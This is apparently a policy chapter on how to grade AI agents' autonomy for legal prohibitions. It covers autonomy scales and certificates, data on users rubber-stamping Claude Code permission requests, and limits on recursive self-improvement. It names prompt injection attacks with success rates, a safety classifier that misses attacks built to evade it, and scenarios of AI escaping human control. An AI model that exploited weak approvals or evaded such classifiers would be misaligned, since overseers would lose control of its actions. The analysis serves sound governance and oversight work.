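The five-level scale that Feng and colleagues published in 2025 is the most useful to a drafter because it comes with a proposed certificate and test, neither of which the SAE driving levels have. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' in-house agents by risk, uses the same five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

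### One task at five levels

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to work without its user's involvement, and they name each level after the user's role. They imagine an agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents on the computer of a user who wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

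At level 1, the user is an operator, who plans the work and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report if the user clicks a button, and offers to complete lines of code when the user starts analysing data. It acts only if the user calls on it or approves its suggestion.

At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. For example, the agent might read and summarise reports while the user develops the hypotheses and analyses the data. If the agent cannot get past a paywall, it tells the user, who might decide to skip the article. The user can change the agent's work or take it over at any time, for instance if the agent keeps repeating the same search.

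A level 3 agent does most of the planning and the work, and treats the user as a consultant. It asks which areas of the literature to explore further and whether its references look reliable. The user can tell the agent to postpone the statistics, and it then rewrites the plan. The user can also pause the agent and comment on its document, but may be unable to edit the document or take over.

At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent shows its plan but does not ask for comments, and it chooses the papers and datasets itself. It turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. Before writing the report, it proposes a casual document in bullet points and asks the user to confirm. A level 3 agent would ask what kind of report the user wanted.

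At level 5 the user is an observer. The agent turns the request into a finished report, with its own analysis and charts, and works around any obstacles. The user can read a log of its activity but can influence the work only by pressing an emergency off switch.

On Sheridan and Verplank's list, the need for consent ends between levels 5 and 6, but this scale has no single cutoff. A level 4 agent needs consent only for consequential actions, and its user may decide in advance which actions count. One user of a level 4 agent might want to approve every email, and another only payments above €10,000.

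The line between levels 4 and 5 is also easy to blur. A level 5 agent gives its user no way to be involved except an off switch. A developer could add a box for typing instructions and argue that the agent was no longer at level 5, even if nobody ever used the box.

### Certificates from an outside body

Feng and colleagues propose a five-step procedure in which an outside body issues "autonomy certificates", digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as the evaluation group METR, or a company.

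1. The developer gives the body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher.
2. The body runs its own private tests on the agent.
3. If the results agree with the autonomy case, the body issues a certificate for that level. If they don't, the developer has to revise the agent or the case.
4. The developer stores the certificate with the agent's other data, where people and other agents can read it.
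5. If the developer changes the agent's model, tools or surroundings, the certificate may no longer be valid, and the developer has to apply for a new one.

The autonomy case is modelled on the safety case, which the British Law Commissions also wanted from car makers. It is a clear improvement on the SAE standard, under which the manufacturer's intention determines the level. But the developer still writes the case, and a commercial certifier that depended on developers' fees would have a reason to be lenient.

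The certificates are mainly meant to help developers decide what to test and which agents to combine. For example, a group made up entirely of level 1 agents would wait for orders, while a group of level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer it. But the certificates could easily also be used for prohibition, if a legislature forbade companies to use an agent for certain tasks unless it had a certificate for level 4 or below. The value of that law would depend on the test used to issue the certificate.

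### A test that measures skill

The proposed test is called an assisted evaluation because a user stands by to help the agent. The user can be a person or another AI agent simulating one.

To assign a level, evaluators first have the agent attempt a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen pass mark, it is at level 5. If it fails, it tries again with a user who only approves or rejects its actions, which is the user's role at level 4. If it fails again, the user also gives feedback and preferences, as at level 3, and so on down the scale. Once the agent passes, the evaluators use the record of what the user did to decide which level it matches. An agent at level 1 would need all five rounds, so evaluators can save money by starting at the level they expect.

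This procedure does not fit the definition of autonomy as a design decision. Suppose two agents book business trips, and their developers let both buy tickets without asking the user. The pass mark is 80% of trips handled correctly. One agent has a better model and scores 85% on its own, so it is at level 5. The other scores 55% alone, 70% when a user can reject its choices and 82% when the user also gives feedback, so it is at level 3. Because neither agent consults the user in practice, the level 3 agent makes more mistakes, even though its lower level suggests that it is safer.

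The grade also depends on the pass mark. If the evaluators raised it to 90%, the better agent would no longer qualify for level 5, even though the agent had not changed.

The test works for an agent that waits for approval. With no user present, such an agent would stop, fail the first round and not be rated level 5. The test goes wrong when an agent fails for lack of skill, because the evaluators then treat its need for help as if the developer had designed it to ask. Feng and colleagues describe what they want to measure in both ways, in one sentence as the user involvement an agent requests and in another as the minimum involvement it needs to succeed.

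The first idea is better for a prohibition. An inspector could lead the agent to an action that should require approval, withhold the approval and see whether the agent goes ahead. The result would not depend on how well the agent books trips.

### Approvers that are not people

Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, "human or AI". In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes the question to an agent with specialised medical knowledge, which makes the chatbot that agent's user.

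If the medical agent is at level 4, it asks the chatbot to approve its consequential actions. Its certificate would be accurate, and a law against level 5 agents would permit it, but no person would have approved those actions. Treating people and software alike makes sense for engineers who want to predict how agents will work together, but a legislature that wanted human control would have to write "a person" wherever the scale has "user".

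*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a newer scheme with the same gap. At level A2, an agent may take a consequential action only after human approval "or equivalent external confirmation", which a second program could presumably supply.

### When one click separates two levels

Requiring a human's approval may do little to reduce an agent's risk. Feng and colleagues compare two agents that try to earn money. The level 5 agent succeeds on its own, while the level 4 agent succeeds only once its user gives a simple approval. A company that tested only unaided success would rate the level 4 agent as safer, although the two carry similar risks in practice. Feng and colleagues use the comparison to criticize AI companies' safety frameworks, several of which treat the ability to complete certain tasks without help as a warning sign.

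It is also a problem for a ban on level 5, which would prohibit the first agent and allow the second. How serious this is depends on what the click covers. An agent might ask "Shall I start?" and then make 300 purchases. Another might show its user each purchase above €500 and wait for an answer. Both users give approval, but the first has approved purchases that nobody has seen. A single click can still be a real decision, as when an officer studies the evidence for one strike and then authorises it. A rule that requires approval therefore has to specify how much one approval can authorise.

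### What other scales grade

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an earlier scale in 2023, which *Defining AI Agents* reproduces. Their scale names each level after the role of the AI, whereas Feng's uses the role of the user. As autonomy increases, the AI moves from tool to consultant, collaborator, expert and finally agent. "Consultant" and "collaborator" also appear on Feng's scale, but there they describe the user. At level 2 of the earlier scale, the AI is a consultant that helps when a person calls on it, while at Feng's level 3 the person is the consultant and the AI does most of the work. Morris and colleagues also link each level of autonomy to the capability that makes it possible, though a capable system can still serve as a tool.

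In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the SAE driving levels to AI agents in general. Their scale runs from A.0, where the system can act only as its principal dictates, to A.5, where it does everything without oversight. They add separate scales for how much an agent can affect its surroundings (which they call efficacy), how complex its goals are and how many kinds of task it can do. Efficacy depends partly on whether the agent acts in a simulation, through people or directly on the physical world.

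The extra scales are useful because very different systems can have the same level of autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place both AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at A.3. AlphaGo can affect only the game, so its efficacy is E.1, while Claude could operate a computer and is at E.3. A ban on systems at A.3 or above would therefore cover AlphaGo unless it also required an efficacy of at least E.3.

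*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) takes the strongest position, arguing that the risks to people grow as users hand more control to a system. Its levels rise as the model takes over decisions that a user or a programmer would otherwise make, and at the top level the model can write and run new code without predefined limits. Because that threshold depends on what the software can do, a coding agent might reach it even if a person approved every command. A ban based on it could therefore cover agents that are low on Feng's scale.

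Both of the other papers allow exceptions. Feng and colleagues think that a level 5 agent may be justified in a closed environment, or where people would only add errors. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system is contained, aligned with people's aims and limited in what it can do.

Zheng and colleagues, engineers at ExxonMobil who keep capability and permission on separate scales, also describe how to choose a permission level. Reviewers start at the highest level that the system's capability allows and lower it one level at a time until the risk is acceptable. A system that is too risky even at the lowest level has to be redesigned. This method suits a company that reviews its own software, since the decision depends on how much risk the company will accept.

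The same level number can mean quite different things on these scales. The table also includes a scale for agents that manage and analyse data, which *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models on the SAE levels.

| Scale | What it grades | What happens at level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | The role of the AI | The AI leads, and a person gives guidance or does part of the work. |
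| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | How independently a system can do its tasks | The system does all its tasks alone in certain circumstances. |
| Feng and colleagues | The role of the user | The user approves consequential actions. |
| Zheng and colleagues (permission scale) | What the company authorises | The agent pursues a goal, and nobody approves the steps. |
| Zhu and colleagues | Who runs work with data | The agent looks for problems by itself and solves them unsupervised. |
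| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* | How independently an agent may act | The agent acts and can pass limited authority to other agents. |

A contract that prohibited "level 4 agents" would thus forbid either an agent that asks before every payment or one that looks for its own work, depending on the scale used.

### Grades for real products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) graded 30 widely used agents, as they stood at the end of 2025, on the five levels. Kevin Feng, the scale's first author, was one of the annotators. The annotators relied on public documents, websites and demonstrations and did not test how the agents behaved, so the grades partly reflect what companies chose to publish.

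Most agents covered a range of levels. Ordinary chatbot conversation is at level 1, but the same product's "deep research" function can range from level 3 to level 5. ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites for its user, ranges from level 2 to level 4 and asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying. Perplexity's Comet, an AI web browser, is at levels 4 to 5. After its user sends a request, it works without asking for such approvals, and the user cannot easily step in until it has finished.

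Business software had the widest gaps between levels of autonomy. Companies can build their own agents in HubSpot's Breeze by filling in templates. Breeze operates at levels 1 to 3 during this process because an employee makes most of the choices. The finished agent can be at level 5, starting work by itself whenever a customer record changes. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without approval.

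Twenty of the 30 products have a documented way to pause or stop the agent. For four that act autonomously, including Breeze, the annotators found none. An off switch is the only control that Feng's scale requires at level 5, its highest level. If these four products really lack one, their users have less control than level 5 requires.

### How people use the approvals they have

While the Index shows what products allow, Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code, shows more of what people do with them. Besides the growth in automatic approval, the study measured how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The length that only one in a thousand stretches of work exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was steady, without jumps when new models came out,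 so users' growing trust was probably part of the reason.

The company also looked at agents that its customers had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Approving each step of a long task soon becomes impractical.

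In a later study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that people were using Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week. Someone who approved each action for that long would have to answer a great many requests. Anthropic has since published figures on how carefully people answer them.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. In August 2026 the company made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team customers. In this mode, Claude Code doesn't ask the user to approve each action. A second program, called a classifier, checks each one and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude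 Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Anthropic supported the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Each tester worked on a coding task and at some point saw a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary permission request. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests.

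A legislature could require both checks, but the experiment suggests that the person would add little. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier had let through, so the two checks together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

The testers' results warrant caution because Anthropic was defending a change to its own product and the testers were working in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. The classifier also still missed 7% of attacks designed to get past it, even after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had attacked it and Anthropic had strengthened it. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves. But the testers' results agree with the older research on automation bias, and they are a serious objection to any rule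 that counts approvals.

The same company had argued in February that a law requiring people to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its August figures give that argument some support, but they also suggest that it is better to ask for consent to a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. The higher rate shows that users read the plans, but not that they would spot a dangerous one, since many may simply have wanted the work done differently.

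These results also count against giving an agent more autonomy because its supervisors have rarely intervened. *ARC* (2026), a compliance scheme for robots, rightly makes permission depend on the setting, so a robot allowed to work alone in a warehouse may need closer supervision in a care home. To reach a higher level, a robot needs more supervised hours and a lower rate of intervention, among other requirements. But Anthropic's testers intervened less and less while the dangerous commands stayed just as dangerous. Judged by intervention rate, their growing inattention would have looked like an improvement in the agent's reliability.

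Auto mode is hard to place on Feng's scale. A program approves each action, but it is not the "user" because it did not make the request. The person who made the request can still interrupt, which rules out level 5. Auto mode is easier to place on the ten-level list, because the machine no longer needs a person's consent and the person has at most a veto.

### The same freedom with different risks

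Two agents with the same permission can also differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, ran 72 prompt injection attacks ten times each against several models. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read.

With permission checks off, an average of 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. In the equivalent mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 19.03% succeeded against the model GPT-5.6 Sol. When another program reviewed Codex's actions, the figure fell to 5.83%.

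Anthropic chose and paid for the comparison, and the test left out the protections in both companies' own browser extensions, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere. But a rule based on levels would have to treat the two agents alike when their checks were off, even though about 200 times as many attacks succeeded against one of them. It would also rate Codex with its automated reviewer as more controlled than Claude without one, even though that Codex setup was much easier to attack in this test.

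### One afternoon with a coding agent

An agent's level can change several times within a session. For example, a programmer might ask a coding agent at one o'clock to explain an old piece of software, which is level 1. At half past one they write a plan together, which is level 2. By two o'clock the agent is doing the work but has been told to ask before it deletes anything, which is level 4. Before going home, the programmer sets it to start by itself whenever a customer reports a fault, and to stop asking questions. If it accepts no input while it runs overnight, it is at level 5.

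The programmer changed only settings, as the dental practice did with its emails, and in Claude Code a keyboard shortcut switches between modes. The user's involvement also depends on the model's behaviour, so it can differ greatly between two sessions with identical settings. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

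Delegation makes grading harder. Suppose the insurance company's agent hands parts of a repair to four sub-agents. Each could have a level 4 certificate because it asks for approval, but the approval comes from the main agent rather than the programmer. ExxonMobil's reviewers met a related problem when they graded the capability of their data-repair system. Each part was at the third level, but the whole was at the fourth because the parts together could find, diagnose and repair a fault. Zheng and colleagues concluded that reviewers should grade the combined system. That is possible if one company runs all of it, but much harder if the main agent adds sub-agents from other suppliers during the job.

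New tools can make an agent more dangerous without changing its level of autonomy. If the programmer connects the agent to the system that pays insurance claims, the user's role stays the same, but a mistake can now send money to the wrong person. Feng and colleagues call the range of things an agent can do its agency, and distinguish it from autonomy. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

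Adding a new tool to an agent can invalidate its proposed certificate, and customers add tools all the time. Of the 30 products in the Index, 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. A developer with 10,000 business customers might face thousands of combinations of tools, and no certifier could test them all. A certifier could test a fixed list of tools and withdraw the certificate from any customer who went beyond it, but somebody would then have to check what each customer had connected.

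A legislature would have difficulty giving each product a single level. If it used the highest level the product can reach, a ban on level 5 would cover Breeze and some ordinary chatbots with a research function, even for customers who only ask them questions. If it used the default settings, the company could change the product's level with an update, as Anthropic did when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. Enterprise customers kept the old default for the time being, so the same product had two defaults.

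The remaining option is to grade each use, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did with Uber's account closures. For an agent, this would require a record of every consequential action, the settings at the time, the tools connected and the person, if any, who approved the action. Many companies do not offer such records. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 products gave customers no way to monitor use, or only a notice when they reached a usage limit. The model's supplier often cannot provide this record either. Anthropic, for example, has no reliable way to tell which requests from a customer's software belong to the same session. The duty to keep the record would therefore have to fall on the business that runs the agent, even though the record might incriminate it.

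## Limits on AI systems that develop AI

AI companies use their own agents to help build new models, which can then do more of the work of building the next ones. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Some of them fear that it will speed up until people can no longer follow or control it, and they have proposed limits, such as requiring a person to take part in the research or making a company wait before it uses a new model for research.

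### The Beijing clause

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and issued a list of things that AI systems should never do. The signatories included the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

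The first item in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI "should be able to" improve or copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". It applies the same limit to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", which matters because a model that helps with AI research usually changes its successor rather than itself.

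It is still unclear how much an AI system has to contribute before it counts as improving itself or creating another. An agent that saves notes on its mistakes may work better later, and one that speeds up the calculations on a company's chips lets the company train a stronger model for the same money. But only an agent that designs and trains a successor clearly falls within the clause.

The clause requires approval from a human, whereas Feng's scale for AI agents allows a second program to give it. But under the clause any human can give it, including a junior engineer or a thief who has stolen the model. Because the approval must be "explicit", the clause rules out a system that goes ahead unless somebody vetoes it. The clause doesn't specify how much one approval can cover.

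The most unusual word is "assistance", which means that a person contributes to the work, whereas approval can be a single click. If a director signed a plan and the AI did everything else, the system would have crossed the red line, because the director would have approved the work without assisting.

How much human help the clause requires depends on how it is read. On a loose reading, a technician who replaces a broken chip is assisting, so every training run complies. On a strict reading, the AI must be unable to do the work without people, so the clause would forbid any model that could carry out AI research alone, even if its owner never let it. The words "should be able to" favour the strict reading, which makes the clause a limit on capability. Companies would find that limit harder to comply with as their models improved, because people would have to remain necessary to the work.

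Unlike many such pledges, the statement outlines a test and who would apply it. It calls on governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, and says developers should demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the red lines. It also calls on scientists to develop tests for the red lines before there is a meaningful risk of a system crossing one.

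The clause changed in later versions. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a ban on developing systems that can "autonomously replicate, improve, seek power or deceive their creators". This wording omits the Beijing clause's conditions of approval and assistance. A model that could improve itself but always asked for approval first would satisfy the loose reading of the Beijing clause, but a ban worded like the summary might forbid a company from developing it.

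The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter of September 2025, suggested as one example a ban on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. The word "significantly" would probably exempt the agent that saves notes. Leaving out "assistance" makes the rule much weaker, because a single human approval would satisfy it, however little people did afterwards.

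The dialogues have since turned to other dangers. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* describes priorities for addressing cyberattacks and biological misuse, and a warning about losing control of increasingly autonomous systems.

### What the company thresholds measure

The leading AI companies set their own thresholds for automated AI research in voluntary safety policies. In the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the threshold is met if the company's models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

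Progress has doubled if one year achieves what previously took two. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes training methods three times as efficient, which multiplies the effective scale of training by 9. Two such years multiply it by 81, so a year of doubled progress must also multiply it by 81, not 18. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling its researchers' productivity, because twice the input does not necessarily bring twice the progress.

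OpenAI and Google DeepMind used similar measures in the 2025 editions of their policies. The table sets them beside Anthropic's.

| Policy | Threshold | What it measures | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could replace the whole research staff. | Capability | Security projects, full logging of AI development, alignment tests and externally reviewed reports |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. | Speed | The same |
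| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. | Capability | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | AI is a superhuman researcher, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. | Capability or speed | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
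| Google DeepMind, 2025, lower level | AI substantially accelerates AI progress. | Speed | Stronger protection against theft of the model |
| Google DeepMind, 2025, higher level | AI could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost. | Capability | Still stronger protection |

None of these thresholds measures whether people are involved. A company with good enough models could reach all of them even if its staff approved every experiment. A company that let a poor model train others unsupervised would break the Beijing clause if the new models were at least as capable as the one that trained them, but it would not reach any of the thresholds.

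Only OpenAI's upper threshold triggers a halt, and it is set at a fivefold acceleration, compared with a doubling for Anthropic's. Anthropic also publishes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them alone. All three companies can rewrite their thresholds. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and in April it clarified the definition of its doubling threshold after readers pointed out it was unclear.

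Forecasters have come closest to publishing a graded scale of research automation. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit group, described four steps in its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*: a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher, a superintelligent AI researcher and general superintelligence. Lifland (2026) used two milestones in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" matches the best humans at AI research and fully automates it, and a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" can automate nearly all white-collar work. These milestones suit forecasts, but they too grade capability.

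### Measuring a doubling

Anthropic's second route depends on a number, which looks easier to check than a person's role in research, but the events of autumn 2026 showed how uncertain that number is.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study by a team from the evaluation group METR of whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 if it included other companies' models. A limit on the pace of AI development would be hard to enforce with measurements this uncertain.

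Outsiders cannot easily narrow the range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's team had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure.

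People who studied the same company reached different answers. Anthropic's risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of two. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra (2026) works at METR but had no part in the study. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra concluded from the study's public report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by early November.

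Anthropic changed its position within days, in documents for its stock market listing. On 2 November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A week later, its report on the new model Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that the model did not seem to have met it. On 10 November the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The last two statements are compatible because the report concerned a single model, while the announcement concerned a trend.

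Counting expected progress makes sense because, as Zinner points out, the research behind a faster trend is over by the time benchmarks show it, and a safety measure that waits for them comes too late. But a forecast is even harder for an outsider to check than a benchmark, and METR could not publish Anthropic's forecast. The filing also does not identify the models concerned or give a date. Anthropic was willing to declare the threshold met partly because doing so did not oblige it to stop work. A company that had to halt its research at a factor of two would have a strong incentive to prefer a method that gave 1.97.

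### Approving a whole training run

The Beijing clause does not require this measurement, since a company can comply at any speed as long as people approve and assist. By 2026 AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, while people still chose the projects and approved the training runs.

Suppose the research director of an AI company approves a 90-day project to train a new model, with a fixed budget and a fixed number of chips. The company's AI agents then choose the training data, run 3,000 small experiments and adjust the training method based on the results. Employees read a weekly summary and repair the machines.

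This satisfies the plain wording of the clause, because the director is human and gave explicit approval, and the repairs are assistance on the loose reading. But the director approved the project before anyone knew what the agents would change or how capable the new model would be. The approval is like saying yes to an agent that asks "Shall I start?" and then makes 300 purchases.

The company could instead require approval for each experiment. At ten minutes each, 3,000 reviews would take one person 500 hours, or about 62 working days, which is nearly the length of the project. Ten times as many experiments would require ten reviewers. Reviewers would also be likely to stop reading the requests, as users of coding agents do when they answer many of them. A rule could require approval only at particular points, such as a change in what the training rewards, but the Beijing clause doesn't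 specify any.

Anthropic has described a limit of its own that addresses part of this problem. According to 杨 (2026), *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a Chinese news report on the listing documents, the company has no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models entirely by itself without substantial human supervision and understanding, even if that becomes technically possible. Requiring human understanding is stricter than requiring human assistance, because the employees who repair machines assist with a training run without understanding what the agents have changed.

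The company's statement describes plans and does not prohibit anything, although the company was considering changing its policy to preserve human control. People may also gradually lose understanding without deciding to give it up. In the same filing, quoted by Zinner, Anthropic warned that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more of the work. The director in the example could still approve projects in good faith after that happened.

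### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed a rule that does not depend on anyone's role in the research. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for companies to slow the improvement of their models, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) set out principles for a law.

In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum and objects to treating it as something a company either does or does not do. At one end, companies have for years used AI to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code that filters data. At the other end, which he calls full recursive self-improvement, models would build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that it would be dangerous for any company to do it.

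He proposes drawing a line between the two ends with a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During that time, nobody could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models.

An inspector would need to establish when the company finished training the model and what it then used the model for, which is easier than establishing whether a director understood a project. Amodei also wants the law to require outside evaluators inside the companies, and they could look at the records. Sixty days is also the same length at every company, just as the ten seconds for a handover are the same for every car under the UN's lane-keeping rules.

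However, the 60-day wait limits the pace of development, not the model's autonomy. On day 61, a company could let the model build its successor without human approval. The wait would slow full recursive self-improvement, but the law would need a separate rule to forbid it.

*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that Anthropic has set itself a wait of only 14 days, though Amodei said the wait might get longer. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards.

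### How much time the wait would buy

A 60-day wait delays research by less than 60 days, because the company keeps using its old model. Suppose the next stage of research would take 90 days with the old model and 60 with the new one. During the wait, the old model does two-thirds of the work. The new model does the remaining third in 20 days, so the stage takes 80 days, 20 more than without the wait.

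If the new model works *s* times as fast as the old one, and the wait ends before the old model has finished, the delay is the length of the wait multiplied by (1 − 1/*s*). Here *s* is 1.5, so the delay is 60 × ⅓ = 20 days. If the new model were three times as fast, the delay would be 40 days. The wait therefore causes the longest delay after a big jump in capability, which is when people most need time to test the model.

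These delays add up over several generations of models, but the total is small. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would postpone them by about two and four weeks respectively. The six-week postponement of Anthropic's next training run gains only two or three days, since other research continues. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) puts the delay to superintelligence at 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day one. Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they do not independently confirm each other. Both are far below the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped in September to gain from pacing.

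Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, attacks the 14-day pledge more bluntly. If AI escaped human control after six more generations of models, and all progress stopped during each wait, the pledge would delay the escape by 84 days. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop unconditionally, whatever its competitors do. Lifland values even the short wait as practice, but would prefer a longer one.

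The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" also leaves room for evasion, and it brings back the measurement problem, since somebody has to compare the new model with the old. If a 5% improvement did not count as significant, a company could make ten in a row and improve its model by 63% without ever waiting. A law could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a wait. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement.

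A second difficulty is separating safety research from capabilities research. Anthropic's pledge covers only work aimed at improving the capabilities of future models, so the company can use a new model for safety research from the first day. That is sensible, but a tool that finds errors in training code helps with both kinds of research. The period covered by the pledge also begins when training ends, so it is unclear whether the company may use an unfinished version for research before then.

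By itself, the 60-day wait also does not require a company to test its model, and it would not stop a model that failed its tests on day 59 from being used in research two days later. Amodei's outline addresses this by adding mandatory risk assessments and a government power to block dangerous models. Both depend on judgements about risk, which Lifland expects to remain contested because the science is immature. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

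An American law would not bind Chinese companies, and each delay it required would reduce the American lead. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland agrees that the lead is limited, but he concludes that the two countries would probably need an agreement. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead.

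## A prohibition drafted two ways

Ways of drafting a prohibition are easier to compare on an electricity grid than in AI research. Grid engineers know in advance which settings a machine can change and can measure the effects, while a limit on AI research has to cover work whose methods change every few months. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with counterparts in six other countries, already advises infrastructure operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop.

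Suppose several countries with connected grids want to turn that advice into a binding rule for AI agents. Their lawyers could write a short clause around a numbered level, taken from the ten-level list:

> No AI agent may operate above level 5 when changing settings on an electricity grid. At level 5, an agent carries out an action only if its supervisor approves.

Or they could write a longer clause about the actions themselves:

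> 1. An AI agent must not disconnect customers, or do anything else whose effects nobody can reverse within ten minutes, unless an authorised person has decided on that action.
> 2. The person must have at least two minutes for each decision, evidence from a source other than the agent about the likely effects, and the authority to refuse. If nobody decides, the agent must not act.
> 3. An AI agent may take other actions without a person's decision if each affects no more than 5 megawatts, together they affect no more than 50 megawatts in any hour, and separate equipment restores the old setting when a reading leaves its safe range.
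> 4. The grid company must keep a sealed record of every action, including who decided, what that person saw and when, and must show it to inspectors on request.

The numbers in this detailed clause are invented, and grid engineers might choose very different ones, but the clause's structure resembles existing designs. *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (2026) describes an agent that may retry a failed connection on its own but needs a person's confirmation before it ends a charging session. The agent may never switch high-voltage equipment, however high its confidence.

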